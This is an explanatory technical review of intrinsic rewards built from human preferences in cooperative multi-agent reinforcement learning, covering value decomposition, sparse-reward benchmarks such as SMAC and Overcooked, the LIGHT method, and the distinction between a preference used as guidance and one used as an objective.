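# Intrinsic rewards shaped by human preferences in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: gains and risks

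## Learning as a team when rewards are rare

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and error, to do one job together. The agents might be robots in a warehouse, cars sharing a road, or soldiers on one side of a computer game. After every step the environment returns a number, called the reward, and training changes the agents' behaviour to increase the total reward. In many team tasks the reward stays at zero until the whole job succeeds, which random behaviour may almost never achieve. One proposed remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the training system computes (often from human knowledge or preferences) and adds to the reward for the task.

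### One reward for the whole team

It is easiest to start with a single agent. At each time step it receives an observation and picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into an action, or into a probability for each action. One complete attempt at the task is an episode. The *return* from step $t$ onward is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

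$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37% of an immediate one. A *Q-value*, $Q(h,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ after history $h$ and then following the policy. Some learning methods estimate Q-values and choose the action with the largest, while others adjust the policy directly. The *task reward*, which much of the literature calls the "extrinsic reward", is the reward that defines success. The *task return* is its undiscounted sum over an episode, excluding anything a designer has added.

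The usual model for a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives the standard definition. The world has a state $s$, which the agents do not observe directly. Each agent $i$ receives a local observation and chooses an action $a_i$ at the same time as the others. The joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ moves the world to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ and yields a single reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the whole team. Because one observation may leave out something important, an agent normally acts on its history $h_i$ of past observations and actions. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent, and the best one has the highest expected return from the start of the episode.

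Local observation makes it much harder to find a good joint policy. Amato counts $|A|^{|O|^H}$ deterministic policies for an agent with $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ possible observations and $H$ steps. With six actions, two observations and three steps, one agent has $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, policies, and two agents have about 2.8 trillion combinations. In the worst case, finding the best joint policy takes essentially doubly exponential time, compared with time polynomial in the size of the system under full observation.

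### Rare success, unclear credit

A task reward is sparse when it is zero on almost every step. The first difficulty is reaching a reward at all. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a chain of five states, in which the best behaviour is to go right every time and collect 10 at the far end. The longer the chain, the less likely a randomly moving agent is to get there. Epsilon-greedy, the most basic exploration method, picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. It works tolerably when small accidental rewards are common, but before the first reward the Q-values contain no information about the task, so even the "greedy" choices are arbitrary.

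Random exploration is less likely to find a rare reward when more agents have to act correctly together. Suppose two agents have six actions each, and a task gives a reward of 1 only if both act correctly for three steps in a row. At each step, one of the $6 \times 6 = 36$ joint actions is right, so uniform random play succeeds on average once in $36 \times 36 \times 36 = 46{,}656$ attempts. With one agent it would succeed once in 216 attempts, and with three agents once in about ten million.

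In one actual exploration schedule, Samvelyan and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps of training. Even if every one of those steps were random, they would allow only about 16,700 three-step attempts, with a roughly 30% chance of at least one success. The example is highly simplified. Real tasks usually allow many successful sequences, but they also tend to run far longer than three steps.

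Agents also need to coordinate their exploration, however thoroughly each explores on its own. Hao and colleagues describe a task in which two agents must both get through a door that stays open only while one of them stands on a switch. One agent has to hold the first switch while the other walks through and holds a second switch on the far side, so that the first can follow. The reward comes when both are through. An agent that explores based on its own local information has no particular reason to stand still on a switch.

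Once a reward arrives, the second difficulty is *credit assignment*, which means working out which agent's actions, at which time, produced the team's result. In the example, an agent that gets its own three actions right still receives nothing 215 times out of 216, because its teammate got something wrong. In those cases, the correct sequence earns the same reward as an incorrect one. When the team does succeed, every agent receives the reward, including one that did nothing.

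Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call an agent's reward "spurious" when it comes from something a teammate did out of the agent's view. They also found a failure they named the "lazy agent". Suppose two footballers learn from goals scored, and one becomes the better shot. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns not to shoot and stops improving. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same two problems, noting that exploration may find a rare reward without showing which actions triggered it. They propose an intrinsic reward built from human expertise.

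### Training together, acting alone

The two obvious ways to train a team both have problems. One is to treat the team as a single agent, but ten agents with six actions each have about 60 million joint actions. The other is to let each agent learn separately and treat its teammates as part of the environment. But the environment then changes as the teammates learn, so the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer hold.

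*Centralized training with decentralized execution* is the common compromise. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use the full state and all agents' observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. The idea came from research on planning, and Amato says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a design principle that covers many algorithms and as the dominant approach to cooperative tasks.

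*Value decomposition* is one way to put it into practice. The original version, value-decomposition networks (VDN), by Sunehag and colleagues, approximates the team's Q-value by a sum of one term per agent:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Training compares this sum with the team reward plus the discounted estimate of future reward, and passes the error back through the sum into each agent's network. VDN learns to divide credit among the agents by fitting the total, without being given individual rewards. In two-player maze tasks, VDN clearly outperformed both fully centralized and fully independent learners.

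For the agents to act separately after training, each agent's best action according to its own $Q_i$ must be part of the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. Researchers call this condition Individual-Global-Max. A plain sum meets it because raising any one term raises the total. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that any mixture with that property also meets the condition, and replaced the sum with a small neural network whose weights cannot be negative, so that $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \ge 0$ for every agent. The weights depend on the full state, so an agent's term can matter a lot in one state and hardly at all in another. The agents no longer need the mixing network after training.

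What QMIX cannot represent exactly is a task in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. The "climbing game", which Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, include among their tests, is a small example. Agent 1 picks a row, agent 2 a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

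| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best cell gives a reward of 11. But while its teammate still chooses at random, agent 1 averages about −6.3 from row 3 and about 3.7 from row 1, so its early experience steers it away from the row it needs.

MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policies directly. Each agent has an actor, the network that holds its policy, and during training a shared critic uses centralized information to estimate the team's expected return. When the return exceeds the estimate, training makes the actions just taken more likely, and a clipping rule limits the incentive to move far from the old policy in one update. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found MAPPO competitive with methods such as QMIX on four cooperative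 benchmarks, with minimal tuning. MAPPO does less than COMA, an older related method, to identify each agent's contribution to the reward. It uses one team-wide comparison for all agents, whereas COMA compares each agent's action with the average over that agent's alternatives while keeping the teammates' actions fixed.

These methods all help to divide up a reward but don't produce one. If every attempt so far has returned zero, VDN and QMIX fit a total of zero, and MAPPO's critic correctly predicts zero each time, so the actors have nothing useful to learn from.

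### The test environments

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released by Samvelyan and colleagues, is a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit is controlled by its own learning agent, which sees only what is within a fixed distance of the unit. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The 14 scenarios range from even fights to one in which six units hold a narrow corridor against 24, and an agent has between 7 and 70 actions, depending on the scenario. Each episode is one battle, which ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat. Success is measured by the win rate, the share of battles won.

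SMAC's default reward already includes shaping (extra reward for intermediate steps), so agents do not normally train on wins alone. *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes the reward as points in proportion to damage dealt, plus 10 for each enemy defeated and 200 for victory, rescaled so that the maximum return is 20. Shaping is used for a practical reason, since *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that learning from only a win-or-lose signal is prohibitively hard in most of the scenarios.

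SMAC has sparse-reward versions, but papers define "sparse" differently. Samvelyan and colleagues offer an option that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) gives a reward only when all enemies are dead, and calls earlier versions "semi-sparse" if their reward also changes when a single enemy or ally dies. By that standard, the sparse setting of Wu and colleagues is semi-sparse, since it gives 200 for a win, 10 for an enemy's death and −5 for an ally's. Agents can earn some of that reward long before their team first wins, so good results in this setting are weak evidence that a method can find a first win without intermediate rewards.

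Another weakness of SMAC is that the armies and starting positions are the same in every episode, so agents can often do well with a memorised sequence of orders. By 2022 the best methods won nearly every battle in most scenarios. To find out why, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents that received only their own identity and the time step. These agents failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. A method that raises the win rate on the original SMAC may therefore just be finding a workable sequence of orders sooner. The replacement benchmark, SMACv2, draws unit types and starting positions at random for each battle, and agents with the same limited information learned no good policy on any of its maps. Ordinary QMIX and MAPPO agents also struggled there. After 10 million training steps, their win rates were very low wherever the enemy had extra units, especially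 in the battles of 20 against 23.

In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid looking for food. Every agent and food item has a level. To collect an item, one or more agents must stand next to it and load it at the same step, and their levels must add up to at least the item's level. A level-1 and a level-2 agent, for example, can collect a level-3 item only by loading it together. The agents earn reward only for food they collect, and an episode ends when the food is gone or time runs out. The return measures success and rises with the amount and level of food collected.

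How sparse the reward is depends on the size of the grid and the need for cooperation. Wu and colleagues use a 10 × 10 grid on which each agent observes a 5 × 5 patch around itself. In the 11 × 11 cooperative tasks of *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), only the newly proposed method earned any reward during training. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) trains in the same environment with added rewards, but removes them for evaluation and reports only the original sparse reward. Otherwise, a team could raise its score by collecting the added rewards.

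Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of the kitchen game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, transfer the soup to a dish and deliver it, for which both receive 20 points. Each cook has six actions, as in the worked example: four moves, waiting, and "interact". The cooks need at least nine successful interactions, plus the walking in between, to deliver the first soup and earn any reward. Episodes last 400 steps and are scored by total reward, which amounts to counting soups. In Forced Coordination, one of the five kitchen layouts, neither cook can serve a dish alone. Carroll and colleagues also found that agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but far worse beside a model of human play, so an Overcooked score depends on which cooks are paired.

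## What makes an added reward intrinsic, and what makes it human

At each step, the training system multiplies the intrinsic reward by a weight $\lambda$ (lambda) before adding it to the task reward:

$$r_t^{\text{train}} = r_t^{\text{task}} + \lambda \, r_t^{\text{int}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the agents learn from the task alone, and the task counts for less as $\lambda$ grows. In a team, each agent can have its own intrinsic reward. Wu and colleagues average these rewards over the agents and add the average to the team reward, so the network that mixes the agents' Q-values still learns from a single number. LIIR, an earlier method they describe, gives each agent the shared task reward plus $\lambda$ times its own intrinsic reward, so teammates no longer maximize exactly the same reward.

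The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the size of the rewards. Overcooked has built-in bonuses, which *GARDEN* (2026), a system for automated reward design, lists as 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when the kitchen needs one, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Preparing a three-onion soup therefore earns $3 \times 3 + 3 + 5 = 17$ points in bonuses, and delivering it earns 20. At $\lambda = 1$ the bonuses add almost as much as the delivery, while at $\lambda = 0.1$ they add only 1.7 points. For its own generated rewards, *GARDEN* used a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked but 0.01 in SMAX, a battle environment similar to SMAC, where the task reward for a win is only 1.

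### A misleading name

The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology. Yuan (2022) explains in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that people with extrinsic motivation act for a specific reward, such as a grade, while people with intrinsic motivation act because the activity is pleasant in itself. The standard example of intrinsic motivation is an infant waving its arms.

The agent receives an intrinsic reward from outside, just as it receives the task reward. A designer writes or trains a function, and the training system evaluates it and passes the resulting number to the agent. Once the two rewards are added together, the agent cannot tell them apart. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) accurately attributes the preferences to a designer, who provides a learning signal to a separate agent. The designer may also observe more than the agent does. In Level-Based Foraging, for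 instance, a person can see the whole grid, while each agent sees a small patch of it.

In practice, an "intrinsic" reward is an added reward that does not itself define success. Whether a reward is intrinsic therefore depends on what the designer counts as success, not on which software produces it. The 3 points for an onion are built into Overcooked, but *GARDEN* treats them as shaping and measures performance by deliveries alone. If the goal of the game were to fill pots, the same 3 points would be a task reward.

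### Novelty, imitation and replacement

Many intrinsic rewards contain no human preference about how to do the task. A novelty reward, for example, encourages agents to reach unfamiliar states. In the simplest version that Yuan describes, the reward for a state is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits so far (or an estimate, when there are too many states to count). The reward is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. A related reward, often called curiosity, is proportional to the error of a network trained to predict what will happen next. Under either reward, a cook could receive as much for standing in an unfamiliar corner as for finding the pot.

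Novelty rewards also shrink as the agent gets used to its surroundings, which Yuan counts as a drawback because the incentive to explore runs out. A designer's bonus has the opposite problem, because it stays the same unless somebody reduces its weight. The thousandth onion earns the same 3 points as the first, even though the cooks learned how to use onions long before.

Imitation learning can also use human knowledge, but it trains agents to reproduce recorded behaviour. *MisoDICE* (2025), for example, ranks recordings of mixed quality, keeps the best as an expert dataset and trains a team to imitate them. If the recorded team did something badly, the imitators have no task reward from which to learn this. Agents trained on the combined reward can depart from the advice when doing so earns enough task reward, provided that $\lambda$ isn't too large. The two approaches overlap, since *MisoDICE*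 uses preference labels to rank the recordings.

Finally, a learned reward can replace the task reward, which removes the first term of the formula. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) present MAGPIE, which learns one reward function per agent from comparisons of behaviour and trains the team on their sum. They object to methods that also use the true task reward, because preference-based learning is supposed to remove the need to engineer one. That is a fair point where no task reward exists. But where one does, dropping it means that nothing else in training counteracts errors in the learned reward, whereas in the combined reward a delivered soup still adds 20. *O-MAPL* (2025) goes further and trains the agents' policies directly from preference labels, without an explicit reward model.

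### Where the human part comes from

The most direct source of human preferences is a designer who assigns points to events. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) uses six such terms in Overcooked, each with an adjustable weight from 0 to 10. Three reward events (potting an ingredient, picking up a dish, picking up soup), and three reward being near the dish dispenser, a pot or soup. Designers who set these weights differently all want soup, but they disagree about how a cook should spend its time. Event bonuses are easy to read and change, but they are only as good as the definition of the event. For example, *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) points out that Overcooked gives its standard 5 points for picking up a cooked soup even if the kitchen will not accept that soup.

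A rule of expert play recommends an action for a situation instead of assigning points to an outcome. Wu and colleagues give the example of a SMAC battle between teams of three marines, where a unit should move if it has fewer than 15 health points or cannot attack. They turn each rule into probabilities over actions because human knowledge tends to be imprecise and to cover only some states. An agent earns more intrinsic reward the closer its action values are to those probabilities.

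Preference labels require less effort from the person. An evaluator picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and a reward model is fitted to many such choices. This is useful for qualities like "fluid teamwork", which, as Mu and colleagues note, are hard to define mathematically. Choosing becomes harder as teams grow, because the evaluator may have to weigh up attackers, defenders and supporters in a single judgement. MAGPIE addresses this by giving each agent its own evaluator.

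Preference labels can also be derived from numerical scores. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), human evaluators give numerical feedback in real time as an agent learns. The system converts each person's scores into comparisons between pairs of behaviours, trains a separate reward model for each person, and has the models vote on which behaviour in a pair is better. A reward model trained on the votes then continues to guide the agent after the people stop giving feedback.

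People can also simply say what they think the agents should do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, pause training at most five times, show a person recordings of the team in a salad-making version of Overcooked, and collect comments. A language model works out which agent each comment concerns, then picks a reward template and fills it in. When the comment is that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion, the result is

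$$r^{\text{int}} = -\lVert \text{position of red chef} - \text{position of onion} \rVert$$

This is a reasonable hint for a chef who has been wandering about, but it doesn't quite match what the person said. The person assigned a job, while the formula reaches its maximum of zero when the chef is at the onion, whatever the chef does there.

The last source is a language model that takes the person's place, either by evaluating behaviour or by writing the reward itself. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes vision-language models, which process images as well as text, as a "scalable proxy for the human annotators", and has them choose one of two segments or state no preference. In *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) propose IMAP, one version of which gives a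 small language model summaries of StarCraft battles, so that its choice can reflect things like whether the units kept formation or died unnecessarily. In *GARDEN* and *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, a language model writes the reward. In all these systems the researchers choose the prompt and the information the model gets, so the reward reflects some of their judgement. It also reflects what the model learned about good play from its training data, which the researchers may not have considered.

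### Whose judgement, and when?

Papers use the word "human" rather freely for rewards from all of these sources. One test is to identify whose judgement affected the reward, and at what stage, and then imagine replacing that person with someone who has different ideas about good play, while keeping the task the same. If the reward would not change, calling it "human" is not very informative.

Wu and colleagues got the "human knowledge" in their LIGHT method by running decision trees over recorded multi-agent data, which produced a list of candidate rules. Human judgement came afterwards, when they selected the few rules that fitted what people know about the game.

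In IMAP-Rule, the version of IMAP without a language model, Bui and colleagues label one attempt as better than another if its task reward was higher. The only human judgement comes from whoever defined the task reward before training began.

MAGPIE has a "teacher" for each agent, which Mu and colleagues say in a footnote may be a script. The teachers in their experiments were scripts, so no person compared any behaviour. Human judgement entered only when the researchers wrote the scoring rules.

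By this test, LIGHT's reward is partly human, MAGPIE's is human in roughly the way that a designer's event bonus is, and IMAP-Rule's is a reworked task reward. These are reasonable engineering choices, since IMAP-Rule gets more information out of a rare signal and scripted labels are easy to produce and repeat. But it is a mistake to treat results obtained with scripts as evidence about people. The theory behind MAGPIE, for example, assumes that preferences are transitive, so a teacher who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A script that compares the total scores of segments always satisfies this assumption, but a tired person watching three agents at once may not. *O-MAPL* has a similar gap, since it presents human preference data as a promising resource but generates its test labels with rules and language models. Success in such experiments shows that an algorithm can make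 good use of consistent comparisons, which is necessary but far from sufficient for learning from people.

The methods that do involve people have to deal with this directly. *Pref-GUIDE* uses a voting scheme. Wang and colleagues give older feedback less weight and adjust weights according to how well the team performs, so that bad advice does less damage.

### Guidance or objective

Preferences from the same source can serve different purposes. For example, a designer might add the rule that a badly wounded unit should move instead of attacking, because teams that protect their wounded tend to win and agents take a long time to discover this through random exploration. This designer would be happy to see the rule broken if sacrificing a unit turned out to make some battles easier to win. Another designer might add the same rule because they want units to survive as far as possible, even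 if that means fewer wins. Both could write the same intrinsic reward, with the same $\lambda$.

The first designer uses the preference as *guidance*, meant to help the agents find good solutions to the task, so it should stop mattering once they have mastered the task. The second uses it as an *objective* that the trained agents should satisfy for its own sake, so it should still apply after that point.

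*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between a research tradition in which people help an agent explore or get unstuck and one in which feedback replaces a reward function that nobody can write down. The paper's example of a household robot that has to put things where its owners want them is a clear case of preference as objective, because the owners' wishes are not a means to some further task. But the two distinctions do not coincide, because a preference can be an objective even when there is also a good task reward, as with the designer who wants units to survive.

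The difference matters because the two uses need rewards with opposite properties. Suppose an Overcooked team can follow one of two strategies. Strategy A delivers ten soups, for a task return of 200, and earns no intrinsic reward. Strategy B delivers nine, for 180, but does it in the way the designer prefers and collects 30 points of intrinsic reward. Ignoring discounting, a team that maximizes the combined reward will choose B when

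$$180 + 30\lambda > 200, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The right range for $\lambda$ depends on whether the designer meant the preference as guidance or as an objective. If it was guidance, B is a failure because the team gives up a soup to follow a hint, so $\lambda$ has to be below two thirds by the end of training. If it was an objective that the designer thinks is worth a soup, A is the failure and $\lambda$ has to stay above two thirds.

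There are two main ways to keep guidance from changing what the team is finally optimized for. One is to reduce its weight to zero during training. *CooT* (2025) describes this as common practice in Overcooked, where the bonuses start high to encourage exploration and gradually disappear until only the sparse task reward is left. The other is to design the added reward so that it cannot change which policies are best, as in potential-based shaping. Either would defeat the purpose of an objective. Once the weight reaches zero, the preferred behaviour is no longer rewarded, and further training can remove it if it lowers task reward even slightly. A reward that leaves the set of best policies unchanged cannot make a fully optimized team favour one of them. An objective has to change that set, if only by ruling out some policies that do equally well at the task.

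Mistakes also have different consequences depending on whether a preference is guidance or an objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a designed reward is best seen as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular training situations in mind, so it can be badly wrong in new ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses one function for the designer's real preferences and another for the proxy that the agent optimizes. When a preference is only guidance, a poor proxy mostly wastes training time, at least if its weight falls to zero early enough for the agents to recover. When it is an objective, the error is part of what the trained team tries to achieve.

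During centralized training, a hint can use information that no single agent has, because the hint is removed before the agents act alone. An objective, however, has to be something the agents can pursue from their own observations. If a designer wants foragers to stay out of each other's way, but each forager sees only the nearest few squares, the foragers can at best satisfy that preference on average.

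Guidance may stay useful indefinitely. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) discusses the "optimal reward problem", which starts from the observation that an agent with limited planning ability, or a limited view of its environment, can do better at a task by optimizing a different reward than by optimizing the task's own. The designer of such an agent might keep the extra reward permanently while caring only about the task. The reward would still be guidance, since the designer would drop it as soon as it stopped raising the task return. A permanent weight therefore does not prove that someone holds the preference as an objective.

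It is often unclear which use a published method is intended for. *GARDEN* evaluates teams by task reward alone, which suggests guidance, yet it keeps the weight of its added rewards constant throughout training (the reference configuration for Overcooked reduces it). Wu and colleagues present LIGHT mainly as a way to explore more efficiently, but their formula for the combined reward contains no decay either. They also count it as an advantage that LIGHT's trained agents follow the human rules more often than QMIX agents do. If the rules were only guidance, this would not matter, because agents that won just as often while ignoring them would be equally good. The rules are about how to win, so in easy battles agents that obey them will usually win too. Testing whether LIGHT has taught its agents to obey the rules or to win would require a battle that a team wins more often by breaking the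 rules.

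## How expert knowledge directs a team's exploration

A designer's preference first affects what the agents try. In the earlier example, two agents must each pick the right one of six actions for three steps in a row, so random play succeeds once in 46,656 attempts on average. Expert knowledge can greatly raise or lower those odds.

### From reward to behaviour

Suppose the designer in this example knows the right actions and adds a small reward whenever an agent takes one. A randomly acting agent picks the right action about one step in six, so it earns the bonus about five times in its first ten attempts (30 steps). It would almost certainly earn nothing from the task reward alone. The agent's Q-values therefore start to differ between good and bad actions long before the team first succeeds.

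A designer who knew that much would have little need for learning agents. More often, expert knowledge only rules out some actions as pointless. If it eliminates three of the six actions for each agent at each step, the pair has 9 joint actions to try instead of 36, and random play among those succeeds once in $9 \times 9 \times 9 = 729$ attempts. Halving each agent's options makes success 64 times as likely, because the factor of two applies to each of the two agents at each of the three steps. With three agents, success would be 512 times as likely. Even a vague hint therefore helps more in a larger team, although the difficulty of the problem grows faster than the benefit of the hint.

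Unlike a shared task reward, the intrinsic reward can also differ between teammates. In the example, an agent that gets its own three actions right still receives its bonuses when its teammate fails, so it can learn without waiting for the one attempt in 216 when the teammate happens to get everything right. Separate rewards can also teach agents different jobs. In the task with the door and the two switches, a designer could reward one agent for standing still on a switch and the other for walking through the door.

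Intrinsic rewards can change the agents' choices only after a learning update. The agents first act, the training system computes and stores the rewards, and the update then changes the agents' networks. In the first few attempts, the odds are therefore still one in 46,656, however good the designer's knowledge is.

Direct advice on actions affects an agent's behavior from the first attempt. In policy shaping, for example, the training system blends an adviser's recommendation into the agent's action probabilities, so bad advice takes effect as quickly as good advice. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model as the adviser and notes that such models tend to be overconfident. Its method therefore runs the model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off to estimate how uncertain it is, then uses that estimate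 to adjust how much the agent relies on the advice.

*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) leaves more to the agent. It adds the language model's recommendation to the agent's observations, and the agent learns when to follow it. In the hardest of three simulated environments, this raised the final success rate by 71% relative to the baseline. Both methods are for single agents. The second would be awkward for a team that has to act without the language model after training, because the trained policy takes the recommendation as an input, whereas an intrinsic reward is used only during training.

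A learned preference changes the team's odds of success less when the agents often act at random. Suppose they use epsilon-greedy exploration, with $\epsilon$ falling linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps. After about 21,000 steps, $\epsilon$ is 0.6. An agent with six actions then takes the right one with probability $0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5$ if that action has the highest Q-value. If this holds for all six choices (three per agent), the team succeeds on average once in $2^6 = 64$ attempts.

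But if a wrong action has the highest Q-value, the agent takes the right one only by random choice, with probability $0.6/6 = 0.1$. If misguided rewards have caused this error in all six choices, one attempt in a million succeeds on average, about 21 times less often than under random play. The table also covers partly wrong guidance and the end of the schedule, when $\epsilon$ is 0.05.

| Choices that guidance gets wrong | Attempts per success, $\epsilon = 0.6$ | Attempts per success, $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
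|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 1 of 6 | 320 | 148 |
| 2 of 6 | 1,600 | 17,000 |
| 3 of 6 | 8,000 | 2 million |
| 4 of 6 | 40,000 | 226 million |
| 6 of 6 | 1 million | 3 trillion |

Early in training, even quite poor guidance can help. At $\epsilon = 0.6$, a team with four wrong choices out of six does slightly better than random play. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, three wrong choices are enough to make success about 42 times rarer than under random play. The calculation holds the Q-values fixed. In practice, a team would begin to correct them, but only after finding the task reward, ideally before random exploration has nearly stopped.

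### LIGHT: turning rules into rewards

In LIGHT, Wu and colleagues convert expert rules into a separate intrinsic reward for each agent. They derive the rules by fitting decision trees to recorded play. A decision tree predicts an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, so each path through the tree is an if-then rule.

People chose the rules, but trained QMIX agents played all the battles in the StarCraft recordings. Wu and colleagues cite a dataset by Zhang and colleagues (2023). *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025), which trains on the same data, explains where it came from. The "expert" recordings come from agents that had trained for two million steps and won 99% of their battles on the map with three marines on each side.

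The rule for that map (move if health is below 15 or attacking is impossible) leaves the direction open. With all three enemies in range, a living marine has eight options in SMAC: four directions, stopping, and three targets. If its health is below 15, the rule favours the four moves. If three marines were all that badly wounded, the rule would reduce the joint actions worth trying from 512 to 64. When no enemy is in range, a marine has five options and the rule favours four of them, so it hardly narrows the search.

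Wu and colleagues then soften the rule by giving moving a probability between 0 and 1, rather than the probability of 1 that a hard rule would give it. Moving becomes the most likely choice, but the other actions remain possible.

LIGHT then compares this distribution with the agent's own, which it derives from the agent's action values. The intrinsic reward for agent $i$ is the negative distance between the two:

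$$r_i^{\text{int}} = -\lVert \phi(p_i^{\text{rule}}) - \phi(p_i^{\text{agent}}) \rVert_2$$

Here $\phi$ is a transformation that puts both into a comparable form. For a simple example without $\phi$, suppose there are three actions, to which the rule gives probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the agent gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The differences are 0.6, −0.6 and 0, so the reward is $-\sqrt{0.36 + 0.36} \approx -0.85$. The maximum reward is zero, which the agent earns when it agrees perfectly with the rule.

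To train the team, LIGHT averages these rewards over the $n$ agents and adds the result to the task reward:

$$r^{\text{train}} = r^{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{\text{int}}$$

If the agent in the example has two teammates who agree perfectly with their rules, the average is −0.28. It gives the team something to learn from even on steps where the task reward is zero. But averaging hides which agent broke its rule, since the team would get the same −0.28 if either teammate had done so instead.

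A separate loss (an error that training tries to reduce) restores that information. It trains each agent's values on that agent's intrinsic reward alone:

$$L_i = \left[ r_i^{\text{int}} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(o_i', a') - Q_i(o_i, a_i) \right]^2$$

where $o_i'$ is the agent's next observation. No task reward appears in this formula, so by itself it would train an agent to follow its rules whether or not the team won. Wu and colleagues add it to the team's loss with a weight of 0.02. The small weight makes sense, because the same $Q_i$ has to serve two purposes: predicting the agent's own future intrinsic reward and contributing to the estimate of the team's return.

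The distance in LIGHT's reward formula depends on the agent's whole distribution over actions, not on the action it then takes. Taken literally, the formula gives a wounded marine with given action values the same intrinsic reward on that step whether it retreats or attacks, so the reward does not directly favour retreating. The rule can still affect behaviour indirectly, because some actions lead to situations in which the agent's values agree better with the rules. Training may also adjust the network through the reward itself, since the reward is computed from the network's output. The equations do not show which effect is larger. LIGHT is less direct than the bonus for right actions in the worked example, and because its reward changes with the agent's own values, it is not guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged.

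### What LIGHT's experiments show

Wu and colleagues tested LIGHT in SMAC and in two Level-Based Foraging tasks, one with four agents and two food items and the other with three of each. The SMAC maps included even battles with three, four or five marines on each side, and one in which two marines face a single zealot, a stronger unit that fights at close range. The five baselines were VDN; QMIX; LIIR; QTRAN, a value-decomposition method that relaxes QMIX's restriction on how agents' values combine; and MASER, which rewards agents for reaching subgoals taken from their own past experience. They ran every method with five random seeds.

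With SMAC's usual dense reward, most methods won nearly every battle between equal teams of marines, so these maps are easy. LIGHT did best with the sparser reward, which still gives credit for kills. In Level-Based Foraging, VDN had a higher return than LIGHT early in training but a lower one at the end. LIGHT can also be added to other methods, and VDN with LIGHT beat a tuned version of QMIX on most of the sparse-reward maps.

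Some of the best evidence that the rules themselves help comes from an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace part of a method to see whether it matters. On two maps, Wu and colleagues replaced the rules' probabilities with random ones, and performance fell. It also fell when they removed the intrinsic reward. Adding an arbitrary reward at every step is therefore not enough. But random probabilities are a weak baseline, and a comparison with plausible rules that nobody had checked would have shown how much the human selection contributed.

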